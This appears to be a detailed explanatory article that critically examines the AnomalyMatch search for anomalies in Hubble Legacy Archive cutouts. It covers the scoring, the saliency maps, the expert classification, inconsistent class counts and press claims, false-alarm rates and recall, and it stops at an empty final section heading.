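A calibrated score is a probability, so 90% of the images that score 0.9 would be anomalies. O'Ryan and Gómez did not calibrate their scores, citing the rarity of anomalies and the small share of the data used to train the network.

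Calibrating the scores would have required a large set of labelled images with a realistic share of anomalies. If one cutout in 10,000 were an anomaly, a random sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten, too few to check what a score of 0.6 or 0.9 means in practice. Somebody would also have had to label all 100,000 cutouts.

O'Ryan and Gómez therefore used only the order of the scores. They took the 5,000 highest-scoring cutouts, about one in 20,000, without setting a minimum score. Squaring every score would change 0.9 to 0.81 and 0.5 to 0.25, but the same 5,000 cutouts would still rank highest.

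The earlier search for interacting galaxies used a score threshold that proved much less reliable in the archive, where such galaxies are far rarer than in the test set used to choose the threshold. O'Ryan and colleagues kept every cutout that Zoobot scored at 0.95 or above. About half the images in the test set showed interacting galaxies, and only about 2% of the test images above the threshold were false alarms. In the full archive, 195,688 cutouts passed. Removing duplicates and using software to filter out many of the false alarms left 27,720 candidates, and O'Ryan then rejected 5,794 of these, or 21%, by eye.

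Using the ranking also let O'Ryan and Gómez decide in advance how many images to review. With a threshold, the number would have depended on how many cutouts scored above it. However, a fixed number is unrelated to how many anomalies the archive contains, so the 5,001st cutout could be just as interesting as the 5,000th.

### Scores in five random files

To see how the scores were distributed, O'Ryan and Gómez picked five of the roughly 1,000 files at random and plotted the scores of the roughly 500,000 images in them. Most scores were close to 0. They had expected few anomalies in a random 0.5% of the data, although they note that the true share of anomalies is unknown. On average, five files would contain about 25 of the 5,000 cutouts they later reviewed.

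The preprint, *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy Archive* (2025), describes the distribution of scores as "highly bimodal", meaning that the scores form two separate groups, one near 0 and one near 1. The journal version describes it as highly skewed towards nominal images. The correction matters because two clear groups would have suggested a natural cutoff score for separating anomalies from everything else. The new description also fits the plot better, since the preprint itself describes the plot as heavily weighted towards zero.

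O'Ryan and Gómez also show example images at different scores:

| Score | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | Star fields and image defects |
| Intermediate | Increasingly, galaxies with ordinary shapes |
| Near 1 | Objects that could be anomalies |

An ordinary spiral may score higher than a star field simply because it looks more like the labelled mergers and lenses, so an intermediate score does not mean that an object is halfway to being an anomaly.

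O'Ryan and Gómez write that defects are "clearly isolated" and that the network handles differences in brightness, noise and size well. The examples illustrate this but do not measure how often it is true. Some defects and star fields still scored high enough to reach the top 5,000.

A low score does not rule out an anomaly either, as the ring galaxies that scored low in the Galaxy Zoo test show. The plot of Hubble scores could not reveal a similar group, because so many nominal images score near 0 that even thousands of missed anomalies would make no noticeable difference.

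### Which parts of an image affected its score

A network could give an image a high score for the wrong reason, such as an unusually bright background. To check for this, O'Ryan and Gómez made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it affected the score. They made the maps with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP as a way to assign each input an importance value for a particular prediction.

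SHAP builds on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. For an image, the payoff is the score and the players are the pixels or larger parts of the image. Suppose that a cutout shows a galaxy with an arc beside it, and that the network gives these invented scores when some parts are hidden:

| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 |
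| Galaxy only | 0.05 |
| Arc only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.95 |

Revealing the arc first raises the score by 0.58, and revealing it after the galaxy raises it by 0.90. The arc's Shapley value is the average, 0.74. The same calculation gives 0.19 for the galaxy. Together they make 0.93, exactly the difference between showing both parts and showing neither. With more parts, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

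Here *F* is the set of all parts, *S* is a set of parts already visible and *f* is the score. The bracket is the change in score when part *i* appears, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*. The value is positive if the part raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

A cutout has 22,500 pixels, and the number of ways to hide some of them has more than 6,000 digits, so software has to estimate the SHAP values. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), Lundberg and Lee's approximations assume that the inputs are independent and that the model behaves linearly. Neither assumption fits well here, because neighbouring pixels in an arc are closely related and a neural network is not linear. O'Ryan and Gómez do not specify which version of SHAP they used.

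They published five maps:

| Image | Where the map showed the strongest effect |
|---|---|
| Gravitational lens | The arc |
| Galaxy merger | The tidal features |
| Edge-on protoplanetary disk | The butterfly shape |
| False alarm | The galaxy's core and a loosely wound spiral arm |
| Star field with a low score | Areas with many stars and gaps between them, which mostly lowered the score |

In the false alarm, the spiral arm extends towards a small object that may be a satellite galaxy, so the arm looks like the tidal tail of a merger. This map is probably the most useful of the five because it suggests a remedy. An astronomer could label some similar spirals as nominal and retrain the network.

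O'Ryan and Gómez conclude that the network bases its scores on the objects in an image. The maps support this for the images shown. In the lens image, for example, the arc had more effect on the score than the galaxy it surrounds, as an astronomer would hope.

But five examples are not enough to establish how the network behaves across the archive. O'Ryan and Gómez chose them from the highest and lowest scores, and only three are correctly identified anomalies. Even with three anomalies chosen at random, all three maps would look right one time in eight if the network relied on the right feature only half the time. The disk may also have been in the training set, since O'Ryan and Gómez had added known disks to it. If so, its map would be little evidence of how the network handles disks it wasn't trained on.

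The maps also show which parts of an image raised the score, but not why. An arc could raise it by being curved, bright or close to a galaxy. A stronger test would be to make maps for several hundred randomly chosen high-scoring images and count how many highlight the expected feature. Another would be to erase arcs from images of lenses, fill the gaps with background sky and measure how much the scores fall.

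Gómez and O'Ryan list SHAP among possible additions to AnomalyMatch. An astronomer labeling images in the program currently sees each image and its score, but no map of which parts of the image produced the score.

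## How did the astronomers review the top-ranked images?

O'Ryan and Gómez took the 5,000 highest-scoring cutouts and used their source IDs to look up their coordinates in the Hubble Source Catalogue. They treated cutouts within 10 arcseconds of each other as one object and kept a single entry for it, which left 1,339 entries.

### Merging everything within 10 arcseconds

A radius of 10 arcseconds is wider than a cutout, which measures 7.5 arcseconds across. O'Ryan already knew from the search for interacting galaxies that a small radius leaves duplicates. In that search, O'Ryan and colleagues first merged entries within 1.5 arcseconds of each other, which reduced 195,688 high-scoring cutouts to 54,757, but they still found duplicates when they looked at the images. After filtering out false alarms, they merged the remaining 41,065 entries again at 5 arcseconds, which removed about a third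 of them.

O'Ryan and Gómez doubled the radius again, to 10 arcseconds, because they wanted to remove every duplicate before an expert spent time on the images and thought two separate anomalies were unlikely to lie so close together. Two cutouts with the same orientation overlap if their centres are less than 7.5 arcseconds apart both horizontally and vertically, so the centres of overlapping cutouts can be up to 10.6 arcseconds apart along the diagonal. A 10-arcsecond radius therefore catches nearly every pair of cutouts that could show the same object.

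The assumption about separate anomalies may fail in galaxy clusters, where lensed arcs and jellyfish galaxies occur. If the 1,339 anomalies were scattered at random over the 21 square degrees of ACS images in version 1 of the catalogue, only about one pair would fall within 10 arcseconds, but clustering makes close pairs more likely. A jellyfish galaxy 8 arcseconds from an arc would share a single entry and label with it in the final list. O'Ryan and Gómez do not report how many objects they lost this way, or how they chose which cutout to keep from each group.

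The wide radius is mostly an advantage for mergers. Two interacting galaxies usually become one entry, so the merger total is the number of systems, not individual galaxies. But some gravitational arcs extend well beyond a cutout, so pieces of one arc could remain as separate entries. O'Ryan and Gómez checked the arcs individually to make sure none was listed twice.

The astronomers give two accounts of the order in which they worked. In their methods section, they write that they visually inspected the 5,000 highest-scoring sources. In their results section, they write that they removed duplicates first and then classified 1,339 images. The second account is probably accurate, because they say they removed duplicates to avoid inspecting them. At one minute per image, removing duplicates first would have cut the work from 83 hours to 22.

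### From shape to class

O'Ryan and Gómez tentatively classified each object by its shape, then checked the literature to confirm or reject the classification. They searched SIMBAD, a database that links astronomical objects to papers about them, for anything within 3 arcseconds of the object's position. They followed up in ESASky, ESA's online sky viewer, which let them zoom out beyond the edge of a cutout and see the same spot in images from other telescopes. Some cutouts showed only a tidal tail, and in ESASky they could see the rest of the merger and find papers about it.

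Many objects had no linked papers. O'Ryan and Gómez classified these by shape alone, comparing them with objects they had already identified from the literature. For example, published work described active jets in only two of the galaxies, but once the researchers knew how these jets looked in the images, they recognised more.

Several classes look alike, and O'Ryan and Gómez separated them by these rules:

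| Choice | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|
| Merger or overlapping pair | A merger has tidal features or a distorted disk. In an overlapping pair, one disk covers part of the other with little distortion. |
| Merger or clumpy galaxy | A merger has a disturbed disk and usually no more than one extra core. A clumpy galaxy has several bright clumps, often in spiral arms that a merger would have destroyed. |
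| Lens or spiral arm | A lensed arc often differs in brightness from the galaxy it surrounds. |
| Jellyfish or other stripped galaxy | A jellyfish galaxy must show a bow shock and be in a cluster. |
| Odd or unknown | An odd galaxy is irregular but fits no other class. An unknown object has a shape that the researchers could not interpret, and it may not be a galaxy. |

The first rule fails for galaxies that are still approaching each other. O'Ryan and colleagues point out that tidal features appear only after the first close pass, so before then a real pair looks the same as a chance alignment.

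Clumpy galaxies are hardest to tell apart from mergers at high redshift. Redshift is the stretching of light by the expansion of the universe, and it increases with distance. Above a redshift of about 1, the light that Hubble sees through its F814W filter left the galaxy as ultraviolet, which comes mainly from young stars. Patches of star formation then stand out while the rest of the galaxy fades, so a single galaxy can look like several interacting ones. O'Ryan and colleagues noticed in their earlier search that this was a particular source of false alarms. In the anomaly list, O'Ryan and Gómez used the category "high redshift" for objects too faint to classify, although they had not measured the distances. Where papers on these objects existed, they did describe distant galaxies.

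O'Ryan and Gómez acknowledge that brightness is a weak guide to lenses. Colour would have been a better one, because a lensed arc is the image of a background galaxy and often differs in colour from the galaxy in front of it, whereas a spiral arm is part of the galaxy it surrounds. In the later search of James Webb images, Dima and colleagues gave their top grade only to arcs with a distinct colour, usually accompanied by a second image of the background galaxy, and marked down many arcs that matched the central galaxy's colour. The Hubble cutouts are grey, so the reviewers could not compare colours.

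The rule for jellyfish galaxies is strict, so the astronomers probably put some real ones in other classes. Many of the odd galaxies are in clusters but lack a bow shock. Many of the unknown objects seem to be losing gas but are not in a cluster. O'Ryan and Gómez suggest that these unknown objects could be jellyfish galaxies too.

The distinction between odd and nominal galaxies is partly subjective. O'Ryan and Gómez describe their odd galaxies as close to nominal, so another astronomer could reasonably have classed some of them as nominal. Astronomers working with Fink, a system that alerts experts to unusual changes in the sky, also conclude in *Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026) that what counts as an anomaly depends on the expert.

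### One person's judgment

O'Ryan and Gómez write in their paper that O'Ryan "acted as the expert classifier". ESA/Hubble reported that both researchers personally inspected the top-rated sources. Both may well have done so, but the paper is the better source for who assigned the classes. It reports no second set of classifications, so it is unknown how often another astronomer would have agreed with O'Ryan.

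Experiments with other astronomers suggest that the answer would vary by class. In *The impact of human expert visual inspection*, Rojas, Collett and colleagues (2023) asked 55 people, most of them lensing researchers, to grade 1,489 images from "certain lens" to "very unlikely". When people saw an image twice, they gave it the same grade 73% of the time, and nearly all the other repeat grades differed by one step. The best participants found about 60% of the known lenses with few false alarms, while more cautious ones found half as many. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would do well. Rojas and colleagues recommend having at least six people grade images independently, mainly because small teams are unreliable on doubtful cases.

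The same experiment gives some reason to trust a clear "yes". When people chose "certain lens" for an image whose true nature was known, they were right 99% of the time. However, Rojas and colleagues did not deliberately include spirals or ring galaxies among the false examples, and spiral arms are the main source of false lenses in the Hubble list. They also used colour images from a ground-based telescope, which are blurrier than Hubble's. *Strong lensing in UNIONS* (2021) reports a similar pattern from another lens search, where agreement was low overall despite written guidelines but highest for the most striking lenses.

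It is easier to test how well people recognise mergers, because astronomers can simulate them. In *Merger or Not*, Lambrides, Watts and colleagues (2021) showed 14 people simulated Hubble images of 24 mergers and 17 isolated galaxies, along with some fake pairs made by laying one galaxy over another. Some people were better at recognising mergers and others at recognising isolated galaxies. *Vision-Language Model Ensembles Achieve Human-Expert Accuracy for Galaxy Merger Classification* (Chiaberge, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of the 41 galaxies were misclassified even after the researchers combined all 14 opinions and allowed for each person's accuracy. Five were isolated galaxies mistaken for mergers, and one was a missed merger.

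Lambrides and colleagues also show how such errors distort a count. If *f* is the true share of mergers in a sample, a classifier will on average report a share of

$$\hat{f} = r_M f + (1 - r_I)(1 - f)$$

where *r_M* is the chance of recognising a merger and *r_I* the chance of recognising an isolated galaxy. The panel's results correspond to 23/24 for *r_M* and 12/17 for *r_I*. Suppose that a classifier with those error rates reviewed 1,000 objects, of which 265 were mergers. The classifier would recognise 254 of the mergers but also mislabel 216 other galaxies, and so report 470.

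O'Ryan labelled a similar share of the Hubble entries as mergers, 47%, but the true share was not necessarily 26.5%. The simulated galaxies were hard to judge because they were very distant, and O'Ryan could also label a doubtful object as clumpy, overlapping or odd. His count can't be corrected with this formula because his error rates are unknown.

The earlier search, in which O'Ryan alone inspected 27,720 candidate interacting galaxies, provides some evidence of his accuracy. O'Ryan and colleagues concede that inspection by one expert at that scale "is not perfect". They reclassified random batches of 500 objects from the finished catalogue and found that about 3% did not belong. This is a good result, but the check covered only one yes-or-no question and only the objects he had kept. They do not say who did the check, and if it was O'Ryan, he may have repeated his own mistakes.

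Dima and colleagues, including O'Ryan and Gómez, later had four experts vote on a grade for each lens and used the lower grade when there was a tie. Other astronomers could still do something similar for the Hubble objects, since O'Ryan and Gómez have published the images and O'Ryan's labels.

### Lenses and mergers that still need confirmation

O'Ryan and Gómez call all their lenses candidates because they did not model them or make follow-up observations. Astronomers usually confirm a lens by measuring the redshifts of the arc and the foreground galaxy, to check that the arc comes from a galaxy far behind. They can also model the lens to test whether the foreground galaxy's gravity would produce an arc of that shape.

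Follow-up observations often confirm good lens candidates. Rojas and colleagues cite a campaign that observed 79 candidates, confirmed 53 and definitely ruled out only four. Most of the rest were probably lenses too, but lacked one of the redshifts needed for confirmation. That success rate may not apply to the Hubble list, which has no grades to separate clear lenses from doubtful ones. Dima and colleagues did grade their 58 candidates, and put 26 in the lowest grade, for weak candidates that might not be lenses.

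Astronomers also need redshifts to show that two apparently merging galaxies are at about the same distance. O'Ryan and colleagues call this the decisive way to remove chance alignments, which are so common that some earlier searches had to discard up to 60% of their candidates. But redshifts are scarce for faint background galaxies, and only 14% of the interacting systems in their catalogue had one. Strong tidal features make a chance alignment much less likely, so the clearest mergers can be identified fairly reliably without a redshift.

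NASA therefore overstated the result when it announced that the researchers had "confirmed" more than 1,300 true anomalies. That total includes images O'Ryan had classified as nominal. Astrobites was more careful and told readers that the labels were not definitive without follow-up observations.

### What "referenced" means

The published catalogue marks each object as referenced or not. In a note, O'Ryan and Gómez define this as whether they used the literature to classify the object, but elsewhere they describe the unreferenced objects as absent from the literature. These definitions differ because a paper can list a galaxy's position and brightness without mentioning its shape. The marks do not seem to follow the note consistently, since 60 of the odd galaxies are marked as referenced even though, by definition, no literature helped to classify them.

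In the James Webb search, the number of new lenses depended heavily on the definition of "new". Dima and colleagues found at least one paper linked to each of their 58 lenses, but for 37 of them, no paper described the object as a lens, so they counted those 37 as new. If they had counted only lenses with no linked papers, they would have had no new lenses.

The search radius also affects which matches are found. SIMBAD may give the position of a galaxy's centre while the Hubble entry marks a clump in its outskirts, and if the two are more than 3 arcseconds apart, the automatic search finds nothing. A wider radius would catch more of these cases but would also pick up papers about unrelated neighbours. O'Ryan and colleagues had used 5 arcseconds and searched two further databases, while Dima and colleagues used only 0.5 arcseconds. One lens appears in both Dima and colleagues' list and the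 Hubble catalogue at positions about 0.8 arcseconds apart, so a 0.5-arcsecond search can miss a match even for the same object.

An object is therefore unreferenced if O'Ryan and Gómez found no relevant paper linked to its position at the time. Every object on the list already had an entry in the Hubble Source Catalogue, and the astronomers who requested an image may have noticed an odd galaxy in the background without writing about it. O'Ryan and colleagues made this point about their own unreferenced galaxies in 2023 and declined to claim them as discoveries. O'Ryan and Gómez searched the same cutouts but do not mention checking their mergers against the 2023 catalogue, so some of their unreferenced mergers may already be in it.

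## What did the search find, and do the counts agree?

O'Ryan sorted the 1,339 entries into 17 kinds of anomaly and one class for nominal images. O'Ryan and Gómez published how many they found in each class and how many of those were referenced. The unreferenced column and the totals below are calculated from their figures.

| Class | Found | Referenced | Unreferenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging galaxies | 629 | 212 | 417 |
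| Odd galaxies | 164 | 60 | 104 |
| Gravitational lenses | 140 | 54 | 86 |
| Unknown shape | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| Gravitational arcs | 39 | 19 | 20 |
| Overlapping galaxies | 39 | 26 | 13 |
| Jellyfish galaxies | 35 | 17 | 18 |
| High-redshift galaxies | 28 | 7 | 21 |
| Galaxies with a jet | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Ring galaxies | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Clumpy galaxies | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Galaxies with an active nucleus | 8 | 4 | 4 |
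| Lensed quasars | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Collisional ring galaxies | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Edge-on protoplanetary disks | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Galaxies with a supernova | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Submillimetre galaxy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **All anomalies** | **1,173** | **424** | **749** |
| Nominal images | 163 | 60 | 103 |
| **Total** | **1,336** | **484** | **852** |

### Mergers and lenses

Mergers make up 54% of the anomalies. Many of the merger images show only one galaxy, which is so distorted that O'Ryan took it to be near the end of a merger or just past it.

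The mergers are the largest group but probably the least valuable addition. O'Ryan's earlier search of the same cutouts produced a catalogue of 21,926 interacting systems. Even if all 417 unreferenced mergers were new to that catalogue, they would enlarge it by only 2%.

New lenses are more valuable because fewer are known. According to Dima and colleagues, catalogues typically contain between a few tens and about 1,000 confirmed lenses, so 86 more would be a substantial addition if follow-up observations confirmed them. Some may already be known to O'Ryan, who had set aside 189 lenses or lensing galaxies during the earlier search.

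Two of the lens candidates appear in ESA/Hubble's *An anomaly from Hubble's archive*, a series of captioned pictures. One shows a compact, reddish elliptical galaxy in front of a blue spiral galaxy that the lens has distorted into an arc. The difference in colour helps identify the lens, but O'Ryan could not see it in the grey cutouts. The other shows an arc curving around the dense core of the lensing galaxy. ESA/Hubble presents both as definite lenses, whereas O'Ryan and Gómez call all of theirs candidates.

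The 39 gravitational arcs, which galaxy clusters produce, are separate from the 140 lenses.

### Jellyfish galaxies, rings and jets

Samples of jellyfish galaxies rarely exceed 200, so the 18 unreferenced ones are a useful addition.

Neither of the two collisional ring galaxies appears in the literature. O'Ryan and Gómez identified both by comparing them with known examples. The 12 ordinary ring galaxies were easier to recognise. Seven of them also do not appear in the literature.

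Thirteen galaxies have what looks like a jet, a narrow stream of matter that shoots out from near the central black hole at close to the speed of light. Astronomers have detected many such jets with radio and X-ray telescopes but have identified only tens in visible light. The best-known example is in the galaxy M87, which the Hubble Source Catalogue splits into several entries. Eight unreferenced jets would be a large addition to this small group, but the evidence for them is weak. O'Ryan and Gómez describe "a small jet or object moving away from the galactic core". A single image cannot show movement, and a small neighbouring galaxy could look much like a jet.

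Some classes depend on information that the cutouts do not contain. A submillimetre galaxy is a dusty galaxy that astronomers identify by its light at wavelengths just under a millimetre, far outside Hubble's range. O'Ryan and Gómez could label one object a submillimetre galaxy only because other astronomers had already studied it. They also relied on the literature to confirm the two supernovae and the two protoplanetary disks, so none of these five objects is new.

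An active nucleus is the bright region around a black hole that is drawing in matter. O'Ryan and Gómez write that seven of the eight galaxies with an active nucleus have a reference, but they mark only four as referenced in their table. They use two definitions of "referenced", which may explain the difference.

### The objects that fit no class

O'Ryan could not classify 43 objects, and none of them has a reference. Some have curved shapes that fit none of his categories. CERN Courier pictures one that resembles the Starship Enterprise. In its announcement, ESA/Hubble called these objects perhaps the most intriguing of all.

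The 43 unclassified objects may belong to known types, because even a familiar object can be impossible to identify in a small grey image, especially if it is faint or only partly in the frame. With colour images or spectra, astronomers might be able to place many of them in existing classes. O'Ryan and Gómez released the objects so that others could try.

Even the objects chosen for publicity have inconsistent labels. ESA/Hubble lists pictures of two mergers, two lenses, a collisional ring and an unknown object. NASA also shows six finds, apparently the same ones, but describes them as three lenses, one merger, one ring and one unclassified object. CERN Courier also counts three lenses. If the six are the same, ESA/Hubble labels one of them a merger, while NASA and CERN Courier label it a lens.

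### Where the missing three objects went

The table adds up to 1,336 objects, three fewer than the 1,339 that O'Ryan reviewed. The discrepancy dates from a revision of the lens list. In the first version of the preprint, *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy Archive*, the table had more lenses and fewer nominal images, and its total was exactly 1,339:

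| | First preprint | Journal paper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenses, referenced | 81 | 54 | −27 |
| Lenses, unreferenced | 138 | 86 | −52 |
| Nominal images, referenced | 33 | 60 | +27 |
| Nominal images, unreferenced | 54 | 103 | +49 |
| All other classes | 1,033 | 1,033 | 0 |
| Total | 1,339 | 1,336 | −3 |

The lens class lost 79 objects, but the nominal class gained only 76. The nominal class gained as many referenced objects as the lens class lost, so the three missing objects must be unreferenced.

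O'Ryan and Gómez released their catalogue on Zenodo, a public repository for research data, as *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy* (2025). It lists 37 jellyfish galaxies, two more than the paper, and one globular cluster, a class that the paper's table does not have. These three extra objects may be ones they had first classed as lenses and then reclassified in the catalogue without updating the table.

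This would also explain the paper's total of 1,176 anomalies. Subtracting the 163 nominal images from 1,339 gives 1,176, while the anomalies in the table add up to only 1,173. Two more jellyfish galaxies and a globular cluster would make up the difference.

The catalogue's version history attributes the revised lens list to "feedback from community". That feedback is the closest thing to an outside check on O'Ryan's classifications, and the revision removed 36% of the lenses, including a third of those marked as referenced. A reference therefore did not guarantee that earlier work had established an object as a lens. The merger count stayed at 629, but there is no sign that anyone gave the mergers similar scrutiny.

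### Other totals that disagree

The paper gives three different numbers of lenses. The table lists 140 in total, and the abstract gives 86 new ones, which is 140 minus the 54 referenced. The paper's list of contributions still gives 138, an outdated count of only the new lenses, from before the revision.

The number of classes also varies. The paper's introduction gives 19, but its table has 18 rows, one of which is for nominal images. That leaves 17 classes of anomaly, the number Gómez and O'Ryan give in the method paper. The Zenodo catalogue has 18 because it adds the globular cluster. The introduction's 19 may be those 18 plus the nominal images.

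ESA and NASA rounded the main total in different ways:

| Announcement | Published figure | Figure from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| ESA's headline | 1,400 "quirky objects" | 1,339 reviewed |
| ESA/Hubble | Nearly 1,400 anomalous objects | 1,339 reviewed, of which 1,176 were anomalies |
| ESA/Hubble | More than 1,300 true anomalies | 1,176 |
| NASA | More than 1,300 objects with an odd appearance | 1,339 reviewed |

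ESA rounded 1,339 up to 1,400, although it is closer to 1,300. ESA/Hubble's claim of more than 1,300 "true anomalies" is a larger problem because it counts the 163 false alarms as finds. NASA's phrase, "objects with an odd appearance", is safer because many of the nominal images do look strange.

### How many were false alarms?

The nominal images are the false alarms, or contamination, among the reviewed objects. O'Ryan and Gómez put the rate at about 10%, but their own numbers give

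$$\frac{163}{1{,}339} = 12.2\%$$

The precision is 87.8%, which corresponds to a contamination rate of 12.2%. In the first preprint, contamination was 87 out of 1,339, or 6.5%, which the text gave as about 6%. The rate nearly doubled because O'Ryan and Gómez reclassified most of the rejected lenses as nominal. The network and its ranking did not change.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which of the doubtful classes an astronomer finds useful. Counting the 164 odd galaxies as false alarms brings the total to 327, or 24%. Counting the high-redshift and unknown objects as well raises the rate to 30%.

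Some of the 163 nominal images may show real anomalies. Most show very small sources with hints of a merger, too unclear for O'Ryan to classify, and sharper images might reveal that some of these are mergers. The rest include image defects and star fields.

The training images may also make the search look more accurate than it was. The network scored all 99.6 million cutouts, including the ones it had trained on, and O'Ryan and Gómez do not mention removing the 375 labelled anomalies from the results. At least one seems to have stayed in, because the table appears to count the lensed quasar they added to the training set. A network should give high scores to images it was trained to treat as anomalies, so these would be easy successes. If all 375 were among the 1,339 objects, the 163 false alarms would all be among the other 964, a rate of 17%.

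All these percentages are based on de-duplicated objects. The percentages among the 5,000 cutouts could be quite different, because a crowded star field might appear in many cutouts but count as one entry, while a small isolated galaxy might appear in only one. O'Ryan and Gómez do not report how many cutouts each class had.

The 12% false-alarm rate is still much lower than on the Galaxy Zoo test images, where on average at least 60% of the top 0.1% were false alarms. However, the Hubble figure covers a far smaller fraction of the ranking, and one person decided what counted as an anomaly after seeing the images. In the Galaxy Zoo test, volunteers' votes had determined this beforehand.

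### How many were new?

O'Ryan and Gómez write that 811 objects, or about 65%, do not appear in the literature, but 811 is only 61% of the total of 1,339. Their table does not match 811 either, since it has 852 unreferenced objects with the nominal images included and 749 without them.

Both figures were already in the first preprint, where the table had 1,252 anomalies after subtracting the 87 nominal images. The percentage probably came from that total, since 811 is 65% of 1,252. However, only 801 anomalies in that table were unreferenced, so 811 may be a mistake or left over from an even earlier count. The revision removed 52 unreferenced lenses, which reduced the 801 to 749, but O'Ryan and Gómez did not update the text.

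If the three missing objects are unreferenced anomalies, the best count of such anomalies is 752 out of 1,176, or 64%. The paper's percentage is therefore nearly right, but its count is about 60 too high. ESA/Hubble's "more than 800" undocumented anomalies should be about 750.

The high share of unreferenced objects is weak evidence of AnomalyMatch's skill at finding new anomalies, though O'Ryan and Gómez argue that it demonstrates the network's potential for future surveys. Of the nominal images, 63% are unreferenced too, so the share would be about the same among the network's false alarms as among its successes. It mostly reflects how many background objects in Hubble images have never been the subject of a paper.

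The share varies more between classes:

| Class | Share unreferenced |
|---|---|
| High-redshift galaxies | 75% |
| Merging galaxies | 66% |
| Gravitational lenses | 61% |
| Jellyfish galaxies | 51% |
| Overlapping galaxies | 33% |
| Lensed quasars | 0% |

Lensed quasars are so sought after that discovering one often leads to a paper. Few astronomers would write about a single faint, distant galaxy, because these are common in deep Hubble images. Mergers, odd galaxies, unknown objects and high-redshift galaxies make up 78% of the unreferenced anomalies, so most of the new finds are either common types of anomaly or objects that O'Ryan could not classify precisely.

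Scientific American called the unreferenced objects "never-before-seen", which is more than a literature search can establish.

### The released catalogue

Other astronomers can check these objects using the Zenodo catalogue, which gives each object's source ID, coordinates and class, and whether it had appeared in the literature. It also includes the grey cutouts, sorted by class. CDS (2025), the astronomical data centre in Strasbourg, hosts a copy of the table.

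Version 1.6 of the Zenodo catalogue dates from 30 July 2025, after the referee commented on the paper but before the journal accepted it. Its description gives a total of 1,176 objects, but the class sizes it lists add up to only 1,054. Most of the gap comes from the odd galaxies, which are listed as 43 instead of 164. The unknown objects also number 43, so the 43 for odd galaxies looks like a copying error.

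The sizes of the image files support the paper's figure of 164. The largest file, at 6.6 megabytes, must contain the 629 mergers, or about 10.5 kilobytes per image. At that rate, the next two files, at 1.8 and 1.5 megabytes, would hold roughly 170 and 140 images. The 1.5-megabyte file matches the 140 lenses, and the odd galaxies are the only remaining class large enough to fill the 1.8-megabyte file.

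With 164 odd galaxies, the list adds up to 1,175. The last missing object may be a supernova, since the catalogue lists one and the paper lists two.

The catalogue's list of classes does not include nominal images, although O'Ryan and Gómez write that their released catalogues do. The listed image files do not include the 163 false alarms, which an astronomer might want to check or use to train another network. According to the catalogue's description, O'Ryan and Gómez classified the objects only by eye, so users should treat the unreferenced ones as candidates.

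### Follow-up since publication

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published new spectra, lens models or reclassifications of the Hubble objects. The 86 new lenses are still candidates, and the 43 unknown objects are still unclassified.

The closest thing to a follow-up is the search for lenses in James Webb survey images by Dima and colleagues. It re-examined the one lens on both lists, this time in colour, but was not intended to check the earlier results.

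Astronomers could make some further checks without new telescope time. The surveys that Dima and colleagues used cover several fields that Hubble had observed first, and the Webb images of those fields are public. Two of the five catalogue objects in O'Ryan and Gómez's printed sample, a lens and a merger, lie in such fields. Astronomers could use the images to compare the colours of a suspected arc and its foreground galaxy, or use the brightness in several filters to estimate whether two apparently merging galaxies are at similar distances.

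## What could the search have missed?

The review of the top-ranked cutouts put precision at about 88%. Recall, the share of all the archive's anomalies that the search found, is unknown because nobody has counted the anomalies further down the ranking.

For example, suppose an astronomer ranks a million images, inspects the first 100 and finds 88 anomalies. The images further down could contain few anomalies or many:

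| | Archive A | Archive B |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies in the first 100 images | 88 | 88 |
| Anomalies further down | 22 | 8,712 |
| Precision | 88% | 88% |
| Recall | 80% | 1% |

The astronomer sees the same 100 images in both cases. Even a perfect ranking would have low recall in archive B, because 100 images cannot show 8,800 anomalies.

### Anomalies ranked below 5,000

The Hubble archive is probably more like archive B, at least for mergers. In their earlier search, O'Ryan and colleagues found 21,926 interacting systems, while the AnomalyMatch list has 629. Even if all 629 are real, that is a recall of 2.9%. The earlier search covered 126 million cutouts and AnomalyMatch covered 99.6 million, but adjusting for this raises the recall only to 3.6%. The true figure is probably below 2%, because O'Ryan and colleagues expected the strict score threshold in their earlier search to discard about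 half of the interacting galaxies.

The main cause was the length of the list, which had room for only 1,339 objects. Even if all of them had been mergers from the earlier catalogue, they would have made up just 6% of it. Because O'Ryan and Gómez count mergers as anomalies, their recall for all anomalies cannot have been much above 7%.

The two searches also found different numbers of other objects:

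| Type | Earlier search | AnomalyMatch search |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting or merging galaxies | 21,926 | 629 |
| Overlapping galaxies | 221 | 39 |
| Gravitational lenses | 189 | 140, plus 39 cluster arcs |
| Galaxies with a jet | 25 | 13 |
| Jellyfish galaxies | 18 | 35 |
| Ring galaxies, both kinds | 6 | 14 |
| Edge-on protoplanetary disks | 9 | 2 |

O'Ryan came across the objects in every row below the first while checking candidate mergers, so those totals are incomplete too. AnomalyMatch found about twice as many jellyfish and ring galaxies, for example. But if the earlier classifications are right, the AnomalyMatch list contains at most 18% of the archive's overlapping galaxies.

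Recall may have been much higher for lenses. Gómez and O'Ryan cite a forecast that the Euclid space telescope will find about 12 lenses per square degree. At that rate, the 21 square degrees of ACS images in version 1 of the source catalogue would contain about 250, although Hubble's deeper images should reveal more. The similar lens totals in the table do not show whether recall was high, because the two lists could contain mostly different lenses, and O'Ryan and Gómez do not report the overlap.

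### Shapes with too few labelled examples

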